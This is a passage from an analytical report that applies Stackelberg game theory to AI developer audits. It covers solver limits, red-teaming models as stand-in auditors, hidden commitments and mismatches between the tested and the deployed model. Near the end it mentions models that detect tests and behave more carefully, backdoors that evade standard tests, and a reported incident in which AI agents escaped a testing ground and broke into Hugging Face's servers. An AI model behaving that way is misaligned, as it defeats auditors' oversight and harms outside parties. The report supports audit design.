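| Flip It, worst loss | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Flip It, optimum found | 63% | 58% | 73% |

The gadget heuristic finds the exact optimum about as often as the others, but when it doesn't, its result can be far from the optimum. These large errors cannot be seen in the medians that Černý and colleagues report. O2UCT finds the exact optimum least often in two of the three families, but its result is always close.

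The shares of games solved somewhat overstate how well EASG performs, because they count a game as solved if any of 30 runs found the optimum. Of the 133 games counted as solved, EASG found the optimum in every run for 82 and in only one run for 23. Letting it add random new strategies during a run raised the share of search games for which it found the optimum from 47% to 55%.

EASG was the fastest of the five methods, but the computing time of all five grew exponentially with the number of game steps. Like O2UCT, EASG checks every pure follower strategy. An earlier preprint, Żychowski and Mańdziuk's *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (2019), reports that this step takes up most of EASG's running time.

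One advantage of O2UCT and EASG is that they can allow for a follower who makes systematic mistakes, whatever form the mistakes take. A linear program can include only mistakes that it can express as linear constraints. Karwowski and colleagues tested all five methods with a follower who sees the leader's probabilities as more even than they are:

perceived probability = (1 − α) × true probability + α / number of actions

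With α = 0.2, an auditor in the release example would perceive a 25% share of fast releases when the true share was only 18.75%. The developer could not exceed that true share without triggering a deep review, so its payoff would fall from 3.5 to 3.375. In the tests, O2UCT and EASG again scaled better than the methods based on linear programs, and their solutions were optimal or nearly optimal.

### Avoiding the full list of responses

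Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2023), in *Coevolution of players strategies in security games*, evolve the follower's strategies as well as the leader's to avoid checking every follower strategy. Their method, CoEvoSG, keeps 200 strategies for each side and alternates between the sides every 20 generations. It scores a leader's commitment against only the 200 current follower strategies, and a follower's strategy by its best result against the ten strongest commitments and ten random ones. When follower strategies were scored against only the strongest commitment, they all adapted to it and became easy for the next commitment to beat.

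The running time of CoEvoSG was almost constant in tests on more than 800 games, with up to 20 steps and 50 locations, mainly because its two populations stay the same size however large the game is. The follower's true best response was among the 200 strategies in over 84% of cases. In the rest, CoEvoSG evaluated the commitment against the wrong response, which can make a poor commitment look good in a general-sum game. Among the games that an exact method had solved, CoEvoSG found the optimum in 29 of 45 Flip It games, 38 of 60 warehouse games and 17 of 60 search games. No other method finished the largest games within 100 hours, so there are no results to compare with CoEvoSG's, and its near-constant running time does not show that its solutions remain good.

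Most of these games are also simpler than an audit, because a pure strategy in the Flip It and warehouse tests is a fixed list of moves that doesn't depend on what the other player does. Only the search games let the leader react to something it observes, and CoEvoSG found the optimum least often in those games.

*Hall of Fame in Coevolutionary Algorithm for Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and Perrault, 2024) adds an archive of past strategies to CoEvoSG. After each generation, the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium between the two populations and stores its mixed strategies. New strategies must then do well against both the archive and the current population. The archive increased running time by 13% and raised the average payoff on the largest Flip It networks from 0.722 to 0.733. However, the baseline figures match those of an early version of CoEvoSG, and the improved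 2023 version had already reached 0.724. On search games with 20 locations, the new version averages 0.106, compared with 0.117 for the exact method.

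## Estimating whether the search reaches a real audit

Researchers have tested these search methods on patrols, warehouses and computer networks. To judge whether a method could handle an audit, a developer has to translate the limits they found into the audit's rounds, reports and tests. Most of this is arithmetic that the developer can do before choosing a solver.

### Counting before solving

1. Multiply together the number of moves open to the developer, the auditor and chance in one round, then raise the result to the power of the number of rounds. This gives the number of endings.
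2. Count the auditor's information sets and multiply by the number of tests. This gives, to within one, the number of yes-or-no variables in Bošanský and Čermák's program.
3. Work out the cost of one exact best response for the auditor, which requires a visit to every ending.
4. Compare these figures with games of a similar structure that someone has tried to solve.

The table below gives the count for the example audit, which has 24 combinations of moves per round. The last column gives the total storage for both players' payoffs at every ending, at 8 bytes per payoff.

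| Rounds | Endings | Yes-or-no variables | Storage for payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,824 | 1,885 | 0.2 MB |
| 4 | 331,776 | 22,621 | 5 MB |
| 5 | 8 million | 271,453 | 127 MB |
| 6 | 191 million | 3.3 million | 3 GB |
| 7 | 4.6 billion | 39 million | 73 GB |

Three rounds should be manageable, but four may be too many. Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, ran Bošanský and Čermák's program on a general-sum version of Leduc poker. With six cards, the program had about 400,000 variables, of which 23,000 were yes-or-no. It took an hour to build, and the solver then failed to improve on its starting strategy within the 5,000-second time limit. A four-round audit needs about 500,000 variables, with almost the same number of yes-or-no variables as the poker program. The outcome also depends on the game. In Goofspiel, a card game in which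 players bid for prizes, the solver improved on its starting strategy within five seconds at about the same size.

The five-round audit has about 11 million nodes. Exact methods have solved Flip It games of that size, but almost no warehouse games. O2UCT has handled trees at least as large as a six-round audit's, but the auditor has far too many strategies for O2UCT to check.

Checking a policy is much easier than finding the best one. An ordinary computer can find the auditor's best response to a given policy in games of up to six rounds, and a large server can do so for seven. Faster computers won't extend these limits by much. Even if solving time grew only in proportion to the size of the game tree, a computer a thousand times faster would add about two rounds.

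Small additions to each round also make a large difference:

| Change to every round | Combinations per round | Endings after five rounds | Endings after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 million | 4.6 billion |
| One more report | 30 | 24 million | 22 billion |
| One more test | 32 | 34 million | 34 billion |
| Each test comes back clean or not | 48 | 255 million | 587 billion |

Real auditors choose from much longer lists of tests. If the auditor picks 5 tests out of 20, a two-round game already has 15 billion possible endings. No exact method described here could solve a game that large, so the developer has to solve a smaller one.

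### Shrinking the audit

The developer can safely simplify its own side of the game. If it merges "minor concerns" and "serious concerns" into a single report, and sends only the merged report in the actual audit, the smaller game describes the audit correctly. This shrinks the five-round tree from 8 million endings to 1.9 million. The developer loses whatever it could have gained from the finer reports, but the solution is still accurate about the auditor's response.

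Merging the auditor's tests is riskier. Suppose the auditor in the release example has two kinds of deep review, worth 1 and 1.2 to it regardless of what the developer has released. Both give the developer the payoffs of Deep. A developer that merges them at their average of 1.1 will conclude that it can release 22.5% of its models fast and still get a light review, for a payoff of 3.45. But a light review is then worth only 1.1 to the auditor, so it chooses the deep review worth 1.2 and the developer gets 0.775. If the developer instead gives the merged review the higher of the two payoffs, it releases 20% of its models fast and gets 3.4.

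Another way to shrink the game is to plan for only a few rounds. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, give a bound on the error. If each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, and no round is worth more than m, then dropping everything after round ℓ changes the value of a given policy by at most

γ^ℓ m / (1 − γ)

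If m is 5 and the acceptable error is 0.5, the developer needs five rounds when γ is 0.5 and 44 when γ is 0.9. A yearly audit is probably closer to the second case. The bound also assumes that the policy and the response stay the same. Near a tie, an error of 0.5 in the auditor's payoff can make the auditor switch to another response, which may lower the developer's payoff by much more than 0.5.

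A short horizon also rules out promises that pay off only later. One of Dibangoye and colleagues' test games is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share of a growing pot or let it continue. The leader's best commitment is worth 1 with a horizon of one or two steps, 2 with three steps and 4.67 with six.

The developer could also assume that the auditor remembers only the previous round. In a five-round audit, this cuts the auditor's information sets from 90,484 to 196. But the sequence form requires perfect recall, so it no longer applies. The assumption is also wrong for any auditor that keeps its files, which may notice a pattern over several rounds and respond in a way that the developer has ruled out.

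Limiting the leader's memory can be just as harmful. In one of Dibangoye and colleagues' games, with a horizon of three steps, the leader gets 0 if it uses the history and −1,000 if it looks only at the current state. In their patrolling game, the restriction doesn't lower the leader's payoff, and with six steps it cuts the computing time from 66 seconds to 4.

### Solving the rest of the audit as it unfolds

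The developer can start with a rough policy, called a blueprint, and improve it for the situation that comes up, instead of solving the whole audit in advance. Ling and Brown show how to do this without lowering the leader's payoff.

The difficulty is that the follower can anticipate the improvement. In audit terms, suppose early evidence is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and the auditor then decides whether to stop or continue. The payoffs are developer first:

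| | Stop | Continue under the blueprint | Continue after a careless improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| **Evidence B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the auditor continues after A and stops after B, so the developer's expected payoff is 1.5. The improvements raise the developer's payoff from continuing after both A and B. But an auditor that expects them will stop after A and continue after B, so the developer's expected payoff falls to 0.5.

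Ling and Brown prevent this by limiting the auditor's payoff in each part of the game. In this example, an improved policy must leave the auditor with at least 0 after A and at most 2 after B, so the auditor has no reason to change its earlier choices. When one early choice could lead to several later situations, the limits must hold for all of them together. An auditor might accept a bad outcome in one situation if the others compensate for it, but not if the developer plans to worsen all of them.

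The saving for an audit could be large. After two rounds of a five-round audit, the reports and tests can form 144 records. Each leaves a three-round problem with about 55,000 endings and 1,884 yes-or-no variables, instead of the 271,453 variables in the full problem. The developer has to solve only the problem that arises, but it must still compute the auditor's best response to the blueprint in the full tree beforehand, which limits the method to about seven rounds.

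In Ling and Brown's tests, search helped most when the full game was too large for the solver. In one set of two-stage games, the blueprint gave the leader an average payoff of 1.17, the full-game solver reached 1.31 in up to 1,000 seconds, and search reached 1.67 with at most 20 seconds per subgame. The gains in poker were only a few percent. In the larger Goofspiel game, search raised the leader's payoff from 5.03 to 5.29 with 100 seconds per subgame and less than 5 GB of memory. The full-game solver needed 18,000 seconds and more than 50 GB to improve at all, but then reached 5.65.

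Loosening the limits on the auditor's payoff raised the result in Goofspiel to as much as 5.56, but it removes the guarantee. In poker, the loosest limits left the leader worse off than the blueprint.

The developer would also have to publish each improved policy before the auditor responds to it, so the method suits an audit with formal stages better than one where both sides act continuously.

### Learning the value of unexplored branches

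Chess programs avoid searching to the end of the game by using a neural network to estimate the value of a position. A single value isn't enough in a Stackelberg game, as with the gadgets that replace subtrees. Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022), in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, train a network to estimate an enforceable payoff frontier. For every payoff the leader might promise the follower from a given position onwards, the frontier gives the most the leader can get.

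Their example can describe an auditor that earns k if it declines a job. If it accepts, the developer can choose an outcome worth 10 to the developer and −1 to the auditor, or one worth −1 to the developer and 1 to the auditor. It has to mix them so that the auditor expects at least k, which leaves the developer with

(9 − 11k) / 2

The position is worth 4.5 to the developer when k is 0 but only 1.75 when k is 0.5. Its value therefore depends on what the auditor could have earned elsewhere, and only the whole frontier shows how it varies.

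A small error in the frontier can greatly reduce the developer's payoff. If the network slightly overestimates how much the auditor can get, the developer may promise a payoff that no outcome provides. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the follower then leaves, and the leader gets −10 instead of the 4.5 it expected. They prevent such promises by keeping the network's output within the range of follower payoffs that the leader can deliver. They also train the network to reduce its largest error, because the average error can be low even when a narrow part of the frontier contains a harmful error. If the error is at most ε at every position, the leader's loss is at most proportional to ε times the depth of the tree.

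The method came close to the optimum on a game with more than 10¹² positions, but that game's simple structure gives the range of follower payoffs directly. In a test more comparable to an audit, two players collected resources on a grid for six rounds, with about 25 combinations of moves per round, which makes the game slightly larger than a six-round audit. The learned policy clearly beat a leader that ignored the follower's incentives, but the optimum for this game is unknown.

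All these games have perfect information, and the leader can send recommendations in the solutions. In the audit, the network would need to learn a frontier for every mixture of hidden configurations.

Dibangoye and colleagues' algorithm allows some hidden information. It builds the leader's policy step by step, and for each partial policy it tracks the situations that the follower's possible responses could have produced, along with both players' payoffs so far. It identifies the follower's best response only once the policy is complete. There are too many partial policies to examine them all, so it examines a sample, and its error depends on how well the sample covers the rest.

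They tested it on five small games with horizons of up to six steps and a 10-minute time limit. The history-based version solved every game they report in at most 209 seconds. Neither a linear program for each follower strategy nor a single mixed-integer program solved any of the games at three steps.

In these games both players see the current state, but they don't have to see each other's actions. The three-round audit fits this format if each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each round. In each round, the developer first sends its report, which becomes the visible state, and then picks its configuration while the auditor picks a test. Each round takes two steps, so the whole audit takes six. The format can include random test results that both sides see, but not a hidden fact that lasts from round to round, such as a dangerous capability that only the developer knows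 about.

### Training the best responses

When computing even one exact best response is infeasible, a developer can train a model to find a good response instead. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version of double oracle that does this. Unlike the original method, it estimates payoffs in the restricted game by simulation and finds new strategies with reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Space Response Oracles*).

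Researchers have used PSRO and methods inspired by it in very large games, including StarCraft. Most versions search for a Nash equilibrium, while others search for correlated equilibria or bargaining solutions, which also apply to general-sum games. Ling and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had used such methods for zero-sum games but not for general-sum Stackelberg games. Three double-oracle variants from 2026 do not fill that gap, because they all solve zero-sum games.

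*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* presents Global PSRO, which trains several candidate strategies at once and keeps the one that would leave the enlarged collection least exploitable by an opponent who can use any strategy. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, its estimated exploitability after about 154 million steps of play was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the next best method. The paper also proves that if a search chooses its next target using only the restricted game, there is some zero-sum game in which it will either fail or have to add every strategy. The method is hard to extend to general-sum games because its measure of quality becomes much harder to compute.

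*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search for solving many similar games. A model trained on earlier solutions proposes 50 starting actions for each player, and double oracle then runs as usual, with its full check at the end. In inspection games with 9,880 actions per player, the search passed this check within three expansions in 91% of cases, compared with 53% when a hand-written rule chose the starting actions. With ten expansions it always passed, after an average of 4.4 best-response calls, while the hand-written rule needed 9.3.

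This idea could be useful for audits that recur every year with slightly different payoffs. It might also help with the evidence example, where the search succeeds only if File is among the starting strategies. But the proposals would have to come from solved Stackelberg games, because File would never have proved useful in earlier runs of ordinary double oracle. The final check would also have to change, because it tests for a Nash equilibrium.

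Virtual Double Oracle, a method by Wang and colleagues that weights new strategies by their past payoffs, worked well on small poker games with exact best responses. They also tested two kinds of weak oracle, one that replaced 10% of the best response's moves with random ones and one that trained against only ten samples of the opponent's play. With these weak oracles, the method did worse in Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel than resetting all the weights, probably because it relied too heavily on early, unreliable responses. Reducing the influence of past play solved the problem, but the best reduction differed between games, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

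Other reinforcement-learning methods do aim for a Stackelberg commitment. They train a single leader policy and, as Garrido-Merchán explains, adjust it by a gradient that includes how the follower's response will change. This can fail when the response changes in jumps. In the evidence example, a developer that starts by never compiling a file faces an auditor that always restricts. Compiling slightly more often lowers the developer's payoff without changing the auditor's response, so the gradient leads back to No file. The developer ends up with a payoff of 1, as it does with double oracle.

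### A red-teaming model in the auditor's place

A developer could simulate an auditor by training a red-teaming model, which searches for inputs that make another model misbehave. This model only approximates the auditor's best response, so it can make a bad commitment look safe.

Suppose deep reviews are worth 1 to the real auditor in the release example, but the red-teaming model that simulates it misses some problems and earns only 0.7 from them. The simulated auditor prefers a light review as long as 2 − 4p is at least 0.7, where p is the share of models released fast, so the developer concludes that it can release 32.5% of its models fast and get 3.65. The real auditor responds with deep reviews, and the developer gets 0.675. If the real auditor is as weak as the red-teaming model, almost a third of models go out fast with only a light review.

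Bighashdel and colleagues point out the same limitation for PSRO. An approximate best response gives only a lower bound on how much a player could gain by switching, so finding no improvement doesn't prove that none exists. In a Stackelberg game, the error can also change which response the developer plans for. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) measures separately how far a learned follower falls short of a best response, but makes no claim about how much the leader's real payoff may then differ from the computed one.

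More testing helps, but it helps least near the point where the auditor would switch responses, and the developer's best commitment usually lies exactly there. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) identifies a follower's best response by repeating the same commitment many times and taking the most common reply, which is reliable only at some distance from the switching point. When the developer releases 24% of its models fast, the auditor gains only 0.04 from choosing Light over Deep, a difference that noise in a simulation could easily hide.

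Research on language models has begun to use leader-follower games, but has so far produced little evidence about commitments to an auditor. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together and found fewer hallucinations, but neither player committed first. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) gives red-teaming as an application, in which an AI provider deploys a model before users look for harmful uses. The provider doesn't know which type of attacker it will face, but it can get clues from the setting in which it deploys the model.

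Balcan and colleagues prove how quickly the provider can learn to use those clues. The provider doesn't always need to identify the attacker correctly, because the same commitment may work well against several types. In some cases it can learn to play optimally even though there is no limit on how many times it might misidentify the attacker. The theory assumes that the provider already knows how each type would respond to any commitment. If a red-teaming model supplies those responses, its errors carry over into the provider's policy.

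The margin δ from robust Stackelberg equilibria offers some protection. If the developer knows that its red-teaming model falls short by at most 0.3, it can require Light to beat the simulated deep review by that amount, which brings the share of fast releases back down to 25%. To estimate the shortfall, it could plant flaws in test versions of its model and count how many the red-teaming model finds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the developer should allow for a larger shortfall than it measures.

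## When the auditor cannot see the commitment

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows the developer's policy exactly. A real auditor may not know the policy, because the developer keeps it private or nobody on the audit team has read it. It may know the policy but not the probabilities behind it, since a safety framework can list the grounds for skipping a safeguard but not how often the developer skips one. It may also test a system that differs from the one customers use.

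If the auditor knows nothing about the policy, the two sides play a simultaneous game. In the release example, this reduces the developer's payoff from 3.5 to the Nash payoff of 5/3. Partial knowledge is harder to analyse because the result depends on how the auditor interprets its evidence.

### Ten past releases

Suppose the auditor in the release example has only the developer's last ten releases as evidence, and now knows which of them were fast. It estimates p as the share that were fast. A light review is better for the auditor when p is up to one quarter, so it reviews the next release lightly if two or fewer of the ten were fast, and deeply if three or more were.

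If the developer commits to p = 1/4, the probability of three or more fast releases in ten is

1 − (0.75¹⁰ + 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ + 45 × 0.25² × 0.75⁸) ≈ 0.47

The developer gets 3.5 from a light review and 0.75 from a deep one, so it expects about 0.53 × 3.5 + 0.47 × 0.75, or 2.2. The developer has kept to its policy and the auditor has counted correctly, so the loss of 1.3 relative to a light review comes from chance alone.

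For any p, let D be the probability of three or more fast releases in ten. The developer's expected payoff is then 3 + 2p − D(2 + 3p).

| Share released fast | Chance of a deep review | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47% | 2.20 |
| 0.20 | 32% | 2.56 |
| 0.15 | 18% | 2.86 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 3.04 |
| 0.06 | 2% | 3.08 |
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 |

The best share is about 0.06, which gives the developer about 3.08. When the auditor could see the policy, a share of 0.2 gave good protection against errors about the auditor's payoffs and lowered the developer's payoff by only 0.1. Here it leaves the developer almost a full unit short of 3.5. Randomising also loses most of its value, since the best mixture now gives the developer only 0.08 more than making every release safe, down from 0.5 when the policy was visible.

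The auditor gets a payoff of about 1.75 when it has to judge the developer's policy from ten releases, compared with 1 when it knows the policy. If the auditor knows the policy, the developer pushes it to the point of indifference. With only ten releases to judge from, the developer stays well back from that point and releases 6% of models fast instead of 25%. This result requires the developer to know that the auditor will count releases in this way.

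### Longer records

The next table applies the same rule to longer records.

| Past releases the auditor sees | Payoff at p = 1/4 | Best share released fast | Payoff at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 0.16 | 3.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.17 | 0.21 | 3.42 |

A developer that stays at p = 1/4 gains almost nothing from a longer record. The observed share still falls on the wrong side of one quarter about half the time, so the developer's payoff tends towards 2.125, the average of 3.5 and 0.75. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* proves that this happens whenever a leader with two actions has a mixed best commitment at which its payoff jumps. The leader can still approach its SSE payoff by keeping a margin from the jump that shrinks as the record grows. Its loss then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.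 With many observations, no commitment beats the SSE payoff by more than a small amount, so the leader cannot gain much from the follower's mistakes.

Noisy observation does not hurt the leader in a zero-sum game, because the follower's errors can only help the leader. In one of the paper's examples, a commitment worth 0.5 to the leader is worth 0.75 when the follower has seen only one past action.

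In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) relate the leader's loss to how random its strategy is. Their bound on the loss shrinks as the follower sees more actions and as the strategy becomes more predictable, and it disappears after one observation if the leader always does the same thing. In their main example, a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian slightly more than half the time. The car earns about 1 if the pedestrian knows this probability, but about −1.5 if the pedestrian has seen the car only once before. They also had people interact with an automated car in a driving simulator, and the less random strategies earned the car more.

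When the auditor cannot see the commitment, the developer has reason to prefer simple rules. A policy of making every release safe is worth 3 to the developer as soon as the auditor believes it, and an auditor who judges by the record will believe it after one past release. A mixed policy takes much longer to demonstrate. A developer with four major releases a year would need 25 years to build a record of 100, and by then the early releases would be weak evidence of its current conduct. It could build a useful record sooner by letting the auditor count smaller decisions, such as whether each update went through the required tests.

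An auditor may also be able to tell only some of the developer's actions apart. It might notice a missing safety report but not a shortened test. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies commitments of this kind and proves that finding the best one is NP-hard. Its experiments on random games suggest that leaders keep most of the value of commitment even when followers can distinguish just two groups of actions, although nobody had proved this at the time.

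### Bagwell's objection

The auditor with ten releases takes the evidence at face value. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a fully rational follower would not do this, and that even slight noise in what such a follower sees removes the advantage of moving first.

In the evidence example, suppose the auditor gets a sign of whether the release under review has a safety file, and the sign is wrong with probability ε. If ε is zero, the developer compiles the file, the auditor approves, and the developer gets 2. Now suppose ε is 1% and the auditor is certain that the developer always compiles the file. The auditor would then treat any sign that the file is missing as an error and approve anyway. But a developer that expects approval whatever the sign shows would skip the file and get 3, so the auditor's certainty is unjustified. The only equilibrium in which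 neither side randomises is No file and Restrict, which gives the developer 1.

The same reasoning applies to the release example. An auditor who is certain that the developer follows its announced policy of p = 1/4 will attribute even ten fast releases in a row to chance. It will keep giving light reviews, so the developer can release everything fast for a payoff of 5. Observing past releases can help the auditor deter this only if it is willing to doubt the announcement.

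In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's objection depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and they give a theory of equilibrium selection that selects it.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for this equilibrium in a game with the same incentives as the evidence example. In audit terms, the developer compiles the file with probability 1 − ε. The auditor always approves if the sign shows a file, and if the sign shows none it approves with probability

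(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

The developer skips the file just often enough that a bad sign is equally likely to be true or false, so an auditor who sees one is indifferent between restricting and not restricting. The auditor restricts after a bad sign just often enough to make the file worth compiling. When ε is 1%, the auditor does not restrict after 49% of bad signs, and the developer gets 1.99. When ε is 10%, those figures fall to 37.5% and 1.875. Both payoffs are close to the 2 the developer would get if the auditor saw the file perfectly.

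Bagwell's equilibrium also exists in this game, so the theory doesn't determine which of the two people would reach. Huck and Müller tested this on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Twenty leaders and twenty followers played each of three versions for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. Followers received a message about the leader's choice on a sealed envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the message was true.

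With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the last round. With 10% noise, only 7 chose it in the first round and 14 in the last. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, the number rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. Leaders whose followers saw everything did slightly worse than those with 1% noise, with 14 of 20 choosing the Stackelberg action at the end, apparently because they were bored.

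The followers' behavior explains most of this result, since they responded to a message indicating the Stackelberg action as if it were true in all but 16 of 212 cases. The experiment is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because followers rarely saw the message for which their response would distinguish that equilibrium from simple trust. The students also had only two choices each and knew the exact error rate, while an auditor has to estimate how unreliable its evidence is.

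Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with more players, such as an audit that also involves a regulator. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, the game with small noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise.

Evidence also takes time and money to collect. An auditor who is already sure of the policy has no reason to pay for a check, which leads back to Bagwell's problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not look at all. Commitment regains its value when followers make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), however, shows that a mixed equilibrium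 preserves the whole value of commitment in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. A law that requires the auditor to examine the developer's conduct, as Illinois's does, avoids part of this problem because the auditor can't save money by skipping the examination.

### An auditor who may not have read the policy

Korzhyk and colleagues model a leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see its commitment. The follower observes the leader's mixed strategy with probability r and otherwise has to guess it. The game is Stackelberg when r is 1 and simultaneous when r is 0. They prove that a strategy that is both an SSE and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice for every r in between, so a leader with such a strategy doesn't need to know r.

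The defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in security games where guards can skip stops and the attacker strikes a single target. In these games, the defender's best commitment also pushes the attacker's payoff as low as the defender can force it, as every Nash strategy does.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When guards had to complete their schedules but the attacker struck only once, the SSE strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. Failures were much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets. A visible guard can deter an attack on a sensitive target, even if the guard would do little good once the attack began. But a defender who faces several attacks and whose guards cannot be seen would rather post them where they reduce the damage most.

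The release example happens to have the useful property, although neither audit example is a security game. The developer plays p = 1/4 in both the SSE and the Nash equilibrium. If the auditor reads the policy half the time and otherwise uses its Nash mixture of reviews, the developer's expected payoff is the average of 3.5 and 5/3, about 2.58, and no other policy gives it a higher payoff.

Other equilibria are better for the developer. At p = 1/4, an auditor who hasn't read the policy is indifferent between its review options and may do light reviews. The developer then gets 3.5 whether or not the auditor reads the policy. Releasing everything fast would yield 5 if the auditor hasn't read the policy and 0 if it has, so the developer would gain by switching only if r is below 0.3.

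The evidence example lacks this property, since compiling half the files is the best commitment but not a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues use the same payoffs to show why a leader might not know which strategy to choose. Compared with compiling half the files, compiling none gets the developer 0.5 more if the auditor hasn't read the policy, but only 1 instead of 2.5 if the auditor has. Compiling half is worthwhile only if r, the probability that the auditor has read the policy, is at least 1/4. Below that, the developer compiles none and gets 1.

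In both examples, a moderate chance of an informed reader is enough to sustain the commitment. But the reader has to learn the real probabilities, and a published framework may not contain them.

### When the tested system is not the deployed one

A deployment policy concerns the system that customers use, while the auditor tests the one the developer provides. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as when the developer updates the model after the audit, changes its standing instructions, or adds a filter that blocks some answers. The developer could also supply a version tuned for the tests. Even the same model could produce misleading results if it detected a test and behaved more carefully than in ordinary use.

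Casper and colleagues argued early on that queries alone can't reveal such differences. An auditor with black-box access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Standard test sets are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

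White-box access makes such flaws easier to find, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model. The auditor needs outside-the-box access to details of the deployment to check this. It could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and later compare it with that of the model in service, but it would also have to check the filters and instructions.

The release example can show what a difference between the two systems does to the commitment. Let d be the probability that a deep review detects a fast release. If the review misses it, let the developer get 3, which is the 5 from an unhindered fast release minus the 2 that a deep review costs it in delay. The auditor gets −3, because it suffers the same damage as after a light review and has done more work. A deep review is then worth 1 − 4p(1 − d) to the auditor, and a light one is still worth 2 − 4p. The auditor accepts light reviews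 as long as

p ≤ 1 / (4d)

| Chance that a deep review detects a fast release | Share released fast | Developer's payoff | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 | −2 |

The auditor never carries out a deep review in these equilibria, but the quality of deep reviews still matters because it determines how credible the threat of one is. If a deep review misses half of all fast releases, the developer can make twice as many fast releases before the auditor finds a deep review worthwhile.

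This result requires the auditor to know that its tests are weak. An auditor that mistakenly trusts them still switches to deep reviews at a share of one quarter, and the developer does best to stay at that share. The mistake protects the public in this example, but relying on it would be dangerous because an auditor that did carry out a deep review would trust a clean result too much.

### Disclosure as a move in the game

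The decision to grant access belongs in the game tree, before the auditor chooses its tests, because access affects both sides' payoffs. According to the table, a developer that can commit to a release policy prefers an auditor with weak tests, so it would not offer better access unless a law, a customer or a contract required it.

A developer that cannot commit may have the opposite preference. If deep reviews detect only half of fast releases, such a developer always releases fast, because Fast gives it a higher payoff than Safe under either review. The auditor responds with deep reviews, and the developer gets 1.5. With reliable tests, the developer would get the Nash payoff of 5/3, so a developer that cannot commit can gain slightly by letting the auditor see more.

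Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output audits. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's position fits the incentive in the table, though a company may also have honest reasons to protect its code. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights.

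A developer can also commit to withholding evidence. In the evidence example, its average payoff of 2.5 depends on the auditor not knowing which releases have a file. If the developer keeps compiling half of its files but starts showing them, the auditor will restrict every release without one, and the developer's average payoff will fall to 1.5. To keep the higher payoff, the developer has to withhold even the good evidence.

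An auditor can defeat this strategy by announcing that it will treat any file it hasn't seen as missing. The developer's best response is then to compile and show every file, which gives the developer a payoff of 2 and raises the auditor's from 0.5 to 1. But this announcement makes the auditor the leader, and it works only if the developer believes the auditor would restrict a release over an unseen file.

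Much of what an auditor learns comes from the developer's employees, whose incentives the two-player model leaves out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this source of information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done.

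Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

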